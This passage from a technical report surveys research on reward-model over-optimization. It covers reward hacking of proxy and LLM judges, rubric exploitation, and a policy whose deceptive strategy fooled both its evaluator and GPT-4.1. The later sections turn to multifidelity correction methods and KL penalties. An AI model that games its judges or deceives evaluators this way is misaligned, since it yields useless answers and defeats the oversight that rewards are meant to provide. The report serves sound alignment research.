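Divergence is also a poor scale for comparing methods. Reinforcement learning took far more divergence than best-of-n, both to raise the gold score and to lower it. At equal proxy scores the two methods were much more alike, though reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak gold score.

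### How much optimization the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If the proxy learns from M comparisons and the policy may move by a divergence of at most K, the achievable gain in the gold score grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

Their theory treats alignment as picking a winner from a large pool. Every possible response has a reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A prompt makes each response admissible with probability p. The policy sees the outcomes of M comparisons and picks an admissible response, while K limits its divergence from a base policy that has no information about the rewards. The average gain is then at most

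σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The two terms in the minimum have separate proofs. To prove the K term, let R be the reward of the chosen response and μ the average reward. For any t > 0, a standard inequality bounds t times the gain by K plus the logarithm of the average of e^(t(R − μ)) under the base policy. Because the rewards are normal, that logarithm is at most t²σ²/2. The gain is therefore at most K/t + tσ²/2, and minimizing this over t gives σ√(2K).

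A set of M comparisons involves at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are admissible. The data contain nothing about any other response, so picking one of those gains nothing on average. The policy can at most find the best of the 2pM, and the largest of many normal variables exceeds their mean by only about σ√(2 log(2pM)).

To show that a policy can nearly reach this bound, Aouad and colleagues take about √(2M) responses and compare every pair to get their full ranking. The policy then draws a random subset of at most e^K admissible responses from these and picks the highest-ranked one. When K and p√M are large, the gain is within a factor of about √2 of the bound. The same law holds with noisy labels, but showing it may take more comparisons.

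Because of the logarithm, additional data increase the gain surprisingly little. Where data are the limit, and ignoring p, doubling the gain requires raising M to the fourth power, for example from a thousand comparisons to a trillion. Aouad and colleagues advise letting K grow in line with log(pM), so ten times as many comparisons would justify raising K by only about 2.3 nats. For best-of-n, that still lets n grow roughly in proportion to M.

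They tested the law with a 70-billion-parameter evaluator and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. M ranged from 600 to 300,000, and best-of-n chose from up to 8,192 responses per prompt. For the smallest proxy, a straight line in √log M accounted for 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score, compared with 80.3% for a line in √M and 57.1% for a line in M. But a line in log M accounted for 99.0%, which is statistically indistinguishable from the √log M result. For the two larger proxies with clean labels, √log M fit significantly better than log M. When random noise changed about a third of the labels, the fits dropped to about 95% or 96%, and log M fit slightly better for the smallest proxy. The data therefore support logarithmic growth more firmly than the exact √log M formula.

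Each peak is the highest gold score over all values of n, so finding it required the evaluator. The fits show how much could be gained by stopping at the best point, but not that someone could find that point from M without the evaluator. The theory also doesn't predict a decline. It assumes the proxy scores each response by its expected reward given the comparisons, so stronger optimization can't lower the expected gold score, though it can with real reward models.

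Besides best-of-n, Aouad and colleagues tried tilting, which multiplies each response's probability by an exponential function of its proxy score. Both methods choose among responses that a fixed model has already produced. Neither trains a policy by gradient steps, which the researchers leave to future work. Reinforcement learning peaked at a much larger divergence than best-of-n in the 2022 experiments, so the 2.3 nats can't be assumed to apply to policy training.

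### Similar agreement, opposite results

A newer kind of proxy is a language model that judges responses in writing, sometimes after reasoning about them at length. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether this reasoning improves training. Their evaluator, the open-weight reasoning model gpt-oss-120b, scored responses from 0 to 9, and they trained judges of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to predict those scores. Some judges gave only a score. Others first learned to reproduce the evaluator's written reasoning and then improved through reinforcement learning. The researchers trained three policies against these judges for up to 1,200 steps.

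Before that, Liu and colleagues measured how well each judge agreed with the evaluator on a fixed set of 738 responses. On their scale, 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement.

| Judge | Agreement | Result of training on it |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, score only | 87.8 | Reward hacking |
| 14B, score only, with grading criteria from the evaluator | 89.7 | Reward hacking |
| 8B, reasoning learned by reinforcement alone | 86.0 | Reward hacking |
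| 4B, reasoning learned by reinforcement alone | 85.1 | Reward hacking |
| 8B, reasoning copied from the evaluator | 89.3 | High evaluator score |
| 4B, reasoning copied from the evaluator | 85.9 | High evaluator score |

The judge with the highest agreement led to reward hacking, while a judge less than a third of its size, with lower agreement, produced policies that the evaluator scored highly. All the policies eventually got nearly the highest possible score from their own judge. Among the judges that gave only a score, larger ones delayed the hacking and let the evaluator's score peak higher, but none prevented the hacking, and neither did a KL penalty. Copying the evaluator's reasoning seems to have been essential, and judges that learned from shorter reasoning trained weaker policies. Size also mattered, because policies trained on a 1.7B judge deteriorated even when it had copied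 the reasoning.

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, got nearly the opposite result. They trained policies for creative writing and evaluated them with a 32-billion-parameter model that was trained on votes on Reddit stories and gave its verdicts without reasoning. The policies were trained with online DPO (direct preference optimization), in which a judge picks the better of two sampled responses and the policy is updated to make that response more likely relative to the other. At every judge size from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, judges that reasoned agreed with the evaluator more often on fixed pairs of stories than judges that didn't. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, the judges that didn't reason trained the better policy, as measured by the evaluator. Their average lead at the peak was 126 Elo points, which on the usual Elo scale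 means winning about two comparisons out of three. In three of the eight cases, the difference was within the margin of error.

The same reversal appeared between two checkpoints of a single judge. A reasoning judge with 4 billion parameters agreed with the evaluator on 79.2% of pairs after 250 training steps and on 82.3% after 300, but training with the 250-step version produced the better policy.

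The two studies conflict less than they first appear to. Raychev and colleagues trained their reasoning judges with reinforcement learning alone, because their evaluator wrote no reasoning to copy. Judges trained that way also led to reward hacking in Liu and colleagues' experiments. In both studies, the most successful proxies reached verdicts in much the same way as the evaluator. Liu and colleagues' evaluator reasoned and the best proxies copied its reasoning, while Raychev and colleagues' evaluator answered directly, as did most of the best proxies.

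Such proxies may also make the same mistakes as the evaluator, in which case it would catch fewer of their errors. Raychev and colleagues suggest something similar, that their evaluator and the judges that only answered share preferences inherited from their original models, but they didn't test it. The length of training may also have mattered. Raychev and colleagues' main runs lasted about 460 steps, while in Liu and colleagues' runs the evaluator's score rose slowly until between steps 700 and 1,000, then quickly.

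### Checking against an answer key

A falling evaluator score might only reflect the evaluator's own quirks. Mathematics offers a way to check, because an answer key can take over the evaluator's role. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a policy of the class of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition problems, with the weaker Flash Lite as a frozen judge. The judge saw the solutions but not the correct answers. Asked to solve the problems itself, it got about 67% right. The policy started slightly below that level and rose to a peak of 72.6%, against 77.3% for a policy trained on the answer key. After the peak, the policy's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, and the judge's verdicts became less and less related to whether the answers were right. An even weaker judge led to faster hacking. (The debate in the title is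 a remedy, in which a second player criticizes each solution before the judge decides.)

So the rise and fall can be real. The policy got better at the task than its judge before it got worse, which is encouraging about what a weak proxy can do if training stops in time.

Some runs never produce a useful improvement. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained policies with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on school-level word problems, using frozen judges that also had no access to the answers. In 12 combinations of policy and judge, average accuracy on new problems never rose by more than 4 percentage points, and in most it ended lower than it began. Yet the judges accepted more and more of the answers. A typical error they accepted was a fluent solution with only the last sum wrong. The 1.5B policy gained 5.4 points when the answer key was the reward, so its failure to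 improve in the other runs was due to the judges. The 0.5B policy gained nothing measurable even from the key, so the judges can be blamed for its losses but not for its failure to improve.

Experiments that vary the policy give mixed evidence on whether a stronger policy exploits a given proxy sooner, although Kenton and colleagues consider a judge weaker than the policy to be the most dangerous case. In the 2022 experiments, policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their peak gold scores at almost the same divergence. Raychev and colleagues found that, with a 4B reasoning judge, an 8B policy peaked at about step 130 and a 4B policy at about step 320. In Wang's experiments, a 0.5B policy fooled a 3B judge 3.5 times sooner than a 1.5B policy fooled a 7B judge, even though the first pair had the larger gap in ability between judge and policy. Wang's twelve combinations were too few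 to separate the effect of that gap from the effect of the judge's own accuracy, and hardly any of the judges were weaker than the policy.

### What a test before training can predict

The results of Liu, Raychev and their colleagues fit an older finding. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) reports only a weak positive correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the policy trained on it. A reward model's score on *RewardBench 2* (2025), a public test set, strongly indicates how well the model will work in best-of-n sampling, but for reinforcement learning a high score is necessary and not sufficient. This difference makes sense because best-of-n chooses among responses from an unchanged policy, while reinforcement learning produces new kinds of response that the test may not contain. Razin and colleagues point out that benchmark accuracy can mislead even at the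 start of training if the policy's responses differ from those in the benchmark.

Tests on the policy's own responses look more useful. Before training, Wang measured each judge's AUC on the policy's answers, the probability that the judge rates a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. The table shows the results for the 0.5B policy, which got 33% of new problems right at the start.

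| Judge | AUC before training | Answers accepted, start → step 150 | Correct at step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.89 | 47% → 58% | 33% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.84 | 57% → 91% | 25% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.84 | 60% → 88% | 30% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.83 | 59% → 94% | 21% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.76 | 60% → 91% | 11% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.76 | 62% → 100% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.74 | 68% → 100% | 9% |

Across all 12 combinations, the policy generally ended up fooling judges with a higher AUC less thoroughly (correlation −0.69). With so few combinations, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from −0.94 to −0.14.

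*Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) uses a related measure. It subtracts each prompt's average score from the proxy's and the evaluator's scores, then correlates what remains. This ignores errors that are the same for every response to a prompt, which is sensible because they don't affect the policy gradient. In one setting, an 8-billion-parameter model wrote short stories, a second copy of it served as the proxy, and Claude Opus 4.1 was the evaluator. When the proxy graded using written criteria, criteria that gave a higher correlation usually led to a better peak. But when it worked from examples of the evaluator's grading, over-optimization could come sooner despite a high correlation. The paper calls the measure a useful heuristic, which seems right.

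Large differences in accuracy between training judges matter in any case. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter policy to answer medical and scientific questions. Each question had its own rubric, or list of criteria, and the reward depended on which criteria a judge decided the answer met. They used a panel of three frontier models from different companies as the evaluator. The weak training judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of scientific ones, while the strong one, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed on 92% of both.

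To track the exploitation, Mahmoud and colleagues took the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met since the last check and measured the share that the whole panel rejected. Under the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Under the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gain, while the policy trained with the strong judge was still improving at the end. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same growth in exploitation under the weak judge.

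The strong judge made the same kinds of mistake as the weak one, such as accepting an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion, but about a seventh as often. We can therefore predict a good deal about how training will go from a gap of 10 or 15 points in agreement, but very little from a gap of two or three points between judges of different kinds, as in Liu and colleagues' table.

### When the policy deceives the evaluator too

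A policy can score highly with the evaluator and still give poor responses. Liu and colleagues read more than 100 responses from one of their most successful policies, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters trained with rewards from the 4B reasoning judge. The policy earned its high scores by consistently using a strategy that deceived the evaluator, and its responses were of little use to the person who had asked. The researchers changed the evaluator's instructions several times to target the strategy, but it kept working.

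The approach also worked on GPT-4.1, which was not used in the experiment. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a popular benchmark in which GPT-4.1 compares responses in pairs, the same policy scored 89.6%, ahead of Google's much larger Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. A second evaluator can therefore fail to expose a problem if it has the same weakness as the first. The other two base models did not do as well with this approach, so the result depends on the policy as well as the judges.

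Proxy training succeeded by the usual measure, since the evaluator's score rose and stayed high, with no sign of over-optimization. One explanation is that the best proxies matched the evaluator closely enough to share its weaknesses, and that training exploited those rather than weaknesses specific to the proxy. If so, matching the evaluator more closely does not help once the evaluator's own errors are what limit the results.

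Other studies show milder signs of the same thing. Raychev and colleagues found that 94% of the stories from one highly rated policy began with the same line. A different, larger model compared the policies from two of their settings and chose those trained on judges that gave only an answer in 42 of 80 cases, too close to half to confirm the evaluator's ranking. Ye and Benton removed the proxy and trained policies directly on the evaluator's scores. The scores rose by 39 points for stories and 18 for research plans, but further training made the outputs lose their variety, and Ye and Benton stopped the runs early by hand. In the 2022 riddle, the proxy's choice from 30,000 responses was an answer about a pothole. The gold model scored it 0.55, higher than "A sponge".

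Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their design leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people really want. They also expect that more capable policies may one day actively manipulate their reward models, in which case the 2022 curves could stop holding. Liu and colleagues' policies already come close to that, although the experiment's results can be explained without intent, since reinforcement would favour a deceptive response however it first arose.

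Mahmoud and colleagues separated errors in applying the rubric from faults in the rubric itself. They had the panel of three models compare the medical policy trained with the strong judge with the original model. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of questions when it had the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it did not. On a seven-point scale, the trained policy's answers had become more complete by about one point, but less accurate by 0.85, less relevant by 1.1 and less concise by 2.9.

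The likely cause is that the rubrics put about 90% of their weight on things an answer should contain and less than 9% on things it should avoid or get right. Listing the facts that belong in a good answer is much easier than listing all the ways an answer can be misleading or long-winded. As training went on, the answers grew longer and made more claims, including more false ones. Using the strong judge instead of the weak one reduced the loss of overall quality from 2.26 points to 0.95 in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. Even in science, though, the panel preferred the trained policy on only 37.6% of questions when it judged without the rubric.

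## Using the evaluator to correct the proxy's gradient

Most experiments with stronger judges used the evaluator only to measure the damage from over-optimization. Engineers also use their best models to guide the optimization. An accurate simulation of a spacecraft or a wing can take hours or days to run, so they use a version with simpler physics or coarser time steps to find possible changes. They occasionally run the accurate simulation to check those changes and correct the simpler model's gradient.

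*Survey of Multifidelity Methods in Uncertainty Propagation, Inference, and Optimization* (Peherstorfer, Willcox and Gunzburger, 2018) reviews several families of such methods. All of them keep using the accurate model, so that the final result is as good as if the engineers had used only that model. Almost all also treat the accurate model as the truth, although it is itself an approximation.

### Matching the evaluator at the current point

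Let f be the evaluator's loss, p the proxy's loss and x₀ the current design. The usual correction replaces p with

q(x) = p(x) + (f(x₀) − p(x₀)) + ⟨∇f(x₀) − ∇p(x₀), x − x₀⟩

The second term makes q equal to the evaluator at x₀, and the third makes their gradients equal there. This property is called first-order consistency. Away from x₀, the proxy contributes only its curvature and higher-order terms. Once the evaluator's value and gradient at x₀ are known, computing q anywhere else requires only the proxy.

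In the running example, f is ½x² and p is ½(x − 1)². Their slopes differ by 1 everywhere, so a correction computed at one point is right at every point. Adding the terms gives q(x) = ½x², which is the evaluator's loss, so a single evaluator gradient removes the whole error floor.

The correction is less perfect if the curvatures differ. Let the proxy be ½c(x − 1)², with curvature c instead of 1. The corrected proxy then has its minimum at

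x = (1 − 1/c)x₀

With c = 2, each correction halves the distance to the evaluator's optimum, and ten of them take x from −2 to about −0.002. With c = 0.25, the corrected proxy's minimum is at −3x₀, so a search that starts at −2 jumps to 6, and the evaluator's loss rises from 2 to 18. The slope at the start was exactly right, but the proxy curves too little, which puts its minimum far past the evaluator's.

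### Comparing predicted with actual improvement

The trust-region test of Alexandrov and colleagues, which accepts or rejects each step and adjusts the radius Δ, prevents such jumps. For a step s, it divides the actual improvement by the predicted one:

(f(x₀) − f(x₀ + s)) / (f(x₀) − q(x₀ + s))

For the jump from −2 to 6, the corrected proxy predicts the loss will fall by 8, but the loss rises by 16. The optimizer stays at −2 and shrinks the radius. If the radius halves after each failure, the next attempt lands on 2, where the loss is no lower than at −2. The attempt after that happens to land on 0.

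First-order consistency guarantees that shrinking the radius eventually works. Suppose the slope of f − p changes at a rate of at most δ. Then q and f differ by at most (δ/2)Δ² within the radius. For a small radius, the predicted improvement is about ‖∇f(x₀)‖Δ, so the prediction's relative error is at most about

δΔ / (2‖∇f(x₀)‖)

If the true gradient isn't zero, a small enough radius makes this error as small as one likes, and the optimizer finds a step that achieves most of the predicted improvement. The evaluator's loss can't keep falling by such amounts forever, so the true gradient must approach zero, and the search approaches a stationary point of that loss.

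The test can only reject bad steps, so it does not replace the correction, even though it needs only scores and the correction needs gradients. Suppose there are two parameters, x and y, the evaluator's loss is ½(x² + y²), and the proxy's loss is ½((x − 1)² + y²). A small gradient descent step on the proxy's loss lowers the evaluator's loss only where the two gradients are less than 90° apart. They are more than 90° apart inside the circle whose diameter runs from the evaluator's optimum at (0, 0) to the proxy's optimum at (1, 0).

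From (0, 2), small steps on the uncorrected proxy lead straight towards (1, 0) and reach this circle at (0.8, 0.4). From there every proposed step raises the evaluator's loss, so the optimizer rejects them all and the radius shrinks towards zero. The final loss is 0.4, compared with 0.5 for training that follows the proxy to the end. The true gradient still has a length of 0.89 there, so the evaluator's loss could fall much further, but only in directions that the proxy's gradient never gives. Used alone, the test therefore only stops training at the best point on the proxy's path.

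### Similar curvature instead of a shared optimum

The update of Woodworth and colleagues from the beginning of this report applies the same correction, with a penalty on long steps in place of the trust region. Their theorem covers noisy evaluator gradients and does not require an accept-or-reject test. It assumes that the curvatures of the two losses differ by at most δ, and that the evaluator's loss L is strongly convex, which means that its curvature is at least some μ > 0 everywhere. If the step size η is at most 1/(4δ), then after K updates a weighted average of the parameters has an expected loss above the minimum of at most

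(5B²/8η)(1 + 2ημ/5)^(1−K) + 2ησ² + G²/μ

B is the initial distance from the optimum, σ² is the variance of the evaluator's gradients, and G measures how inexactly each update minimizes the corrected proxy. More updates shrink the first term, smaller steps shrink the second, and more computation on the proxy shrinks the third. The distance between the two optima doesn't appear. For the proxy with c = 0.25, δ is 0.75 and the largest permitted η is ⅓. Each update then removes 31% of the remaining distance to the optimum instead of overshooting it.

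For convex losses in general, Woodworth and colleagues compare the number of evaluator gradients needed to come within ε of the best loss. Ignoring constants, it is

ordinary SGD: HB²/ε + σ²B²/ε²

with the proxy: δB²/ε + σ²B²/ε²

where H is the largest curvature of the evaluator's loss. The proxy reduces only the first term. The second comes from noise in the evaluator's gradients, and an information-theoretic limit prevents any method that learns about L only through such gradients from doing better. With H = 100, δ = 1 and B = σ = 1, the counts are:

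| Target accuracy ε | Ordinary SGD | With the proxy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,100 | 110 |
| 0.01 | 20,000 | 10,100 |
| 0.001 | 1,100,000 | 1,001,000 |

The proxy saves 90% of the evaluator gradients at low accuracy and 9% at high accuracy. Total computation can increase because each update requires many steps on the proxy. The method therefore makes sense when evaluator gradients are much harder to obtain than proxy gradients.

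The theorem also requires the evaluator's gradients to be unbiased. The correction reproduces whatever gradient it receives, so if it received x + 0.1 instead of x in the running example, training would settle at −0.1.

Neural networks have non-convex losses, for which the guarantee is weaker. Woodworth and colleagues prove that the squared true gradient, averaged over the run, is at most

48(L(w₀) − L*)/(ηK) + 8σ²

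The noise term remains regardless of the step size or the length of the run. The researchers don't know whether this reflects the method's real behaviour or only their proof. In an experiment with an image classifier, the evaluator was the training loss on all 50,000 images of CIFAR-10 and the proxy was the loss on 2,560 of them. Training on the small set alone levelled off at 65% test accuracy. The corrected method did better, and for about the first 25 passes over the full data it could also beat AdamW, a standard optimizer.

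Chayti and Karimireddy (2022), in *Optimization with Access to Auxiliary Information*, remove the leftover noise term for non-convex losses. They first consider an uncorrected alternative, which takes one step on the evaluator's gradient and then K − 1 steps on the proxy's. They prove that this can leave an average squared gradient of order ζ², the absolute bias, even if the two losses have identical curvature. In the running example, with a step size of 0.1 and nine proxy steps after every evaluator step, x ends up moving back and forth between 0.85 and 0.94. The error floor remains because the proxy steps undo the progress from each evaluator step.

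Their corrected method also takes many proxy steps for each evaluator gradient, but every one of them uses

∇p(y) − ∇p(x₀) + ∇f(x₀)

where x₀ is the point at which the evaluator last supplied a gradient and y is the current point. In the running example this equals y, the exact true gradient. When the gradients are noisy, a running average of the evaluator-minus-proxy difference replaces the last two terms. The leading term in the number of evaluator gradients is then proportional to δ times the variance of that difference, whereas for ordinary SGD it is proportional to the evaluator's largest curvature times the variance of its own gradients. If both gradients come from the same random examples, much of the noise cancels in the difference.

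Chayti and Karimireddy tested this on handwritten digits, with rotated copies of the images as the proxy's training data. Larger rotations made the uncorrected alternation less accurate but hardly affected the corrected method. Chayti and Karimireddy also tried training on the proxy first and then on the evaluator alone. This was slower than the corrected method with images rotated by 90°, but faster in a one-parameter problem where the proxy's curvature differed from the evaluator's by ten times the evaluator's curvature. A proxy whose curvature is that wrong is more useful for finding a starting point than for guiding each step.

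Neither theory gives the size of δ, except in special cases such as the logistic regression with made-up labels, where it is zero. Chayti and Karimireddy acknowledge that the assumption doesn't hold in general for the deep-learning applications they have in mind, although the method worked in their experiments.

### Evaluators that return only scores

People, laboratory tests and most judge models provide no gradient with respect to the trained parameters. One can estimate the slope along a random direction by moving the parameters slightly forwards and backwards along it and comparing the scores. But when there are many parameters, a random direction is usually almost perpendicular to the gradient, so each pair of scores gives very little information about the gradient.

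Maheswaranathan, Metz and colleagues (2019), in *Guided evolutionary strategies*, use the proxy gradient to choose better directions. They draw a random change ε, score the model at x + ε and x − ε, and estimate the gradient as

(β/2σ²) · ε · (f(x + ε) − f(x − ε))

where σ sets the size of the changes and β scales the result. A share α of the variance of ε is spread over all n directions. The rest goes to the directions spanned by the last k proxy gradients. If the changes are small, the average of the estimate is

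β((α/n)∇f + ((1 − α)/k)P∇f)

where P projects a vector onto those k directions. For any α above zero, this average points less than 90° away from the true gradient and vanishes only where the true gradient does. The estimate is still biased, but the bias can't turn the average step uphill or create an error floor.

The proxy's gradient can point the wrong way without doing harm. A proxy gradient at 120° to the true gradient would increase the loss if training followed it directly. Here the gradient only determines a line, and the difference between the evaluator's two scores determines which direction to move along it.

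Searching along a proxy gradient can lower the loss much faster than undirected search. For a quadratic loss with 1,000 parameters, equal curvature in every direction and one pair of scores per step, the formulas of Maheswaranathan and colleagues imply that undirected search lowers the loss by at most 0.1% per step on average. Searching only along a single proxy gradient at 60° to the true one lowers it by 8.3%. Even if the angle is 85°, the best choice for a single step is to search only along the proxy gradient.

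Ignoring them over a whole run is risky. At the point (0.8, 0.4) in the earlier example, the proxy gradient is exactly perpendicular to the true one, so P∇f is zero and only the undirected part of the search can make progress. Since the angle is usually unknown, Maheswaranathan and colleagues set α to ½ in all their experiments. The method improved on both undirected search and direct use of the proxy gradient on their example problems.

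They list straight-through estimators as one source of such proxy gradients. The rounding unit with a target of 0.3 shows how a pair of scores can help. With the coarse gradient alone, its weight kept crossing the threshold at 0.5, and its loss averaged 0.105 instead of the best possible 0.045. The corrected method measures the loss at w + 0.1 and w − 0.1 before each step. If the two losses differ, it uses the slope between them, and if they are equal, it uses the coarse gradient. Starting from 1.205 with a step size of 0.1, the coarse gradient brings the weight down to 0.575 in nine steps. The measured slope there is 1, so the next step takes the weight to 0.475. After that, whenever the weight drifts above 0.4, the measured slope pushes it down again, so the output stays at 0 and the loss at 0.045.

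Neither gradient would have been enough on its own. The measured slope is zero at the starting point because both nearby weights round to 1, and the weight never settles under the coarse gradient. In a network with millions of weights, a pair of scores gives the slope in only one direction, so the choice of direction matters much more than it does here.

The policy gradient method doesn't require a corrected proxy gradient, since the evaluator's scores for the policy's own responses already give an unbiased gradient. The only problem is that this method needs many scores.

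### Many proxy scores and a few evaluator scores

A control variate is a quantity that one can average cheaply and that varies together with the quantity of interest. For a policy gradient, the proxy's scores can play this part. Let the proxy score N responses, and let both the proxy and the evaluator score n others. Then estimate the gradient as

average over the N of r̂(y)∇log π(y) + average over the n of (r(y) − r̂(y))∇log π(y)

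The first part is the ordinary proxy gradient, and the second is an estimate of its bias with the sign reversed. Their sum equals the true gradient on average, and a bad proxy affects only the noise.

To see how much, take one entry of the gradient. Suppose r∇log π and r̂∇log π each have a variance of 1 in that entry, with correlation ρ. Let w be a weight that multiplies the proxy's score in both parts, which leaves the average unchanged. The difference r − wr̂ then contributes a variance of 1 + w² − 2wρ per response. The two batches are independent, so the variance of the estimate is

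w²/N + (1 + w² − 2wρ)/n

With N = 10,000, n = 500, w = 1 and ρ = 0.9, this is 0.0001 + 0.0004 = 0.0005. The 500 evaluator scores alone would give 1/500 = 0.002. Using the proxy with 500 evaluator scores is therefore as precise as using 2,000 evaluator scores alone.

With ρ = 0.3, the variance is 0.0001 + 0.0028 = 0.0029, which is worse than having no proxy. Subtracting a score that has little to do with the evaluator's adds more noise than it removes. The remedy is to give the proxy less weight. The best choice is w = ρ/(1 + n/N), and the results are:

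| Correlation | Evaluator alone | Proxy at full weight | Proxy at the best weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.0020 | 0.0005 | 0.00046 (w = 0.86) |
| 0.3 | 0.0020 | 0.0029 | 0.0018 (w = 0.29) |

At full weight, the proxy in this example helps only if the correlation is above about 0.53. Even with unlimited proxy scores, the variance can't fall below (1 − ρ²)/n. At a correlation of 0.9, each evaluator score is therefore worth at most 5.3 evaluator scores without the proxy, and at 0.3 it is worth at most 1.1.

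Proxy scores also cost something. For a fixed budget, Peherstorfer and colleagues give the best achievable variance, relative to spending everything on the evaluator, as

(√(1 − ρ²) + ρ√κ)²

where κ is the price of a proxy score divided by that of an evaluator score. In their version, the proxy also scores the evaluator's samples as part of its own larger batch, which changes little. Suppose an evaluator score costs a dollar and a proxy score a cent, roughly the prices that Lambert gives for labels from people and from AI models. With ρ = 0.9, the best plan buys about 21 proxy scores for every evaluator score and reduces the variance to 28%. With ρ = 0.3, the variance is still 97% of what the evaluator alone would give, so the proxy is hardly worth the trouble.

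The correlation between the proxy's and the evaluator's scores depends on the policy. In the earlier example with three responses, it is 0.81 under the initial policy and −0.93 under the policy that uncorrected training reaches near step 300. Corrected training would not reach that policy, because it follows the evaluator's gradient on average, but the correlation can still change during training. The trainer can keep a running estimate of it from the responses that both have scored, and adjust w accordingly. w is best set from earlier batches, because fitting it to the same responses it will be applied to brings back a small bias.

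Rare errors are harder to correct. Suppose the proxy badly overrates a response that the policy gives once in 10,000 times. A batch of 10,000 proxy scores contains that response once on average, but 95% of the evaluator's batches of 500 don't contain it. Most updates therefore reinforce the bad response, and about one in twenty contains a correction about twenty times as large as the usual reinforcement. The reinforcement and the corrections balance out if each step is small. However, gradient clipping would mostly shrink the updates that contain corrections, which would restore part of the bias.

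This method leaves the proxy unchanged. One could also retrain the proxy on the same evaluator scores, which would raise the correlation for later updates.

### Savings in engineering problems

Two methods from 2025 combine trust regions with control variates. *BISTRO* (Dixon, Bomarito and colleagues, 2025) uses them one after the other. Its optimizer minimizes the corrected proxy within a fixed radius while far from the optimum. It switches permanently to stochastic gradient descent with a control-variate gradient when the evaluator's estimated loss rises from one step to the next.

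The reason for switching is that the proxy's optimum differs from the evaluator's. Near the evaluator's optimum, the proxy's shape may fit the evaluator worse than a simple quadratic approximation does, and noise matters more than curvature. This agrees with the counts for Woodworth and colleagues' method, where the proxy's curvature helped a lot at low accuracy and little at high accuracy. Dixon and colleagues also give a condition for the second phase to be worthwhile in the long run: the control variate must reduce the noise variance by a larger factor than it increases the work per step.

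The largest test in the BISTRO paper was the re-entry of a space shuttle with uncertain lift and drag. The optimizer chose 20 numbers that set the shuttle's angles over a 2,000-second flight, aiming to end near a target without abrupt changes in control. The accurate simulation used time steps of 0.2 seconds and the proxy used steps of 20 seconds, which made the proxy's gradient about 90 times faster to compute. Ordinary stochastic gradient descent and two methods that use the proxy only to reduce noise needed 29 times as much computation as BISTRO to reach a similar result. BISTRO also ended at a different and better local optimum, so some of its advantage may come from the route its long early steps happened to take.

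On a test function with one parameter, Dixon and colleagues compared BISTRO with two older trust-region methods, one of which uses a proxy. When the proxy was reasonably similar to the evaluator, BISTRO reached the minimum about three times as fast as either. They also tried a proxy whose main term was the evaluator's multiplied by −1.6, so that it had hills roughly where the evaluator had valleys. With this proxy, BISTRO was 2.8 times as fast as the older method that uses no proxy and 28.4 times as fast as the older method that uses one, so the misleading proxy made the older approach about ten times slower than using none. Dixon and colleagues tuned BISTRO's settings for this function, so these results probably overstate its advantage somewhat.

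BISTRO needs gradients from both simulations, but *Multi-Fidelity Stochastic Trust Region Method with Adaptive Sampling* (Ha and Mueller, 2025) describes an optimizer that needs only noisy scores. The optimizer fits a local model to scores at a few nearby points, preferably scores from a proxy, uses the model to propose a step, and checks that step with the evaluator. It keeps a running measure of each proxy's usefulness, which rises when the proxy's proposal lowers the evaluator's estimated loss by enough and falls otherwise. If the measure is too low for every proxy, the optimizer relies mainly on a local model of the evaluator. For each score it needs, it predicts whether a control variate or the evaluator alone would take less computation, and uses that one.

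In one run on a two-parameter test function, Ha and Mueller set a budget equal to 500 evaluator runs and supplied two proxies, which used 30% and 10% as much of the budget per run as the evaluator. Their method completed 24 iterations and reached a loss of 0.109, while the same kind of method without proxies completed 11 and reached 0.308. The optimizer used the 10% proxy at the start, stopped using it when its proposals no longer helped, and returned to it later. It never used the 30% proxy, whose optimum was on the far side of the search area.

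## Limiting and refreshing a proxy reward model during training

Control variates and trust regions need evaluator scores throughout training. Trainers who don't correct the proxy gradient can still limit the effect of its errors by keeping the policy where the proxy is accurate, stopping before the evaluator's score falls, or retraining the proxy on the policy's current outputs.

### What a KL penalty does to the update

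The KL penalty in the RLHF objective is the usual way to keep a policy close to its starting point. In the policy gradient, it changes the score of a response y from r̂(y) to

r̂(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y))

A response that has become twice as likely as under the reference model loses 0.69β points, and one that has become half as likely gains as much. Training settles when the adjusted scores of all responses are equal, which happens when π(y) is proportional to

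π_ref(y) · e^(r̂(y)/β)

The penalty uses only probabilities, so it restrains good changes as much as bad ones. Take the earlier policy with probabilities of 0.69, 0.30 and 0.01, evaluator scores of 0, 1 and −1, and proxy scores of 0, 1 and 2. With the initial policy as the reference, training to the end gives these results:

| β | Final probabilities | Evaluator's average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44, 0.52, 0.05 | 0.47 |
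| 0.63 | 0.29, 0.61, 0.10 | 0.51 |
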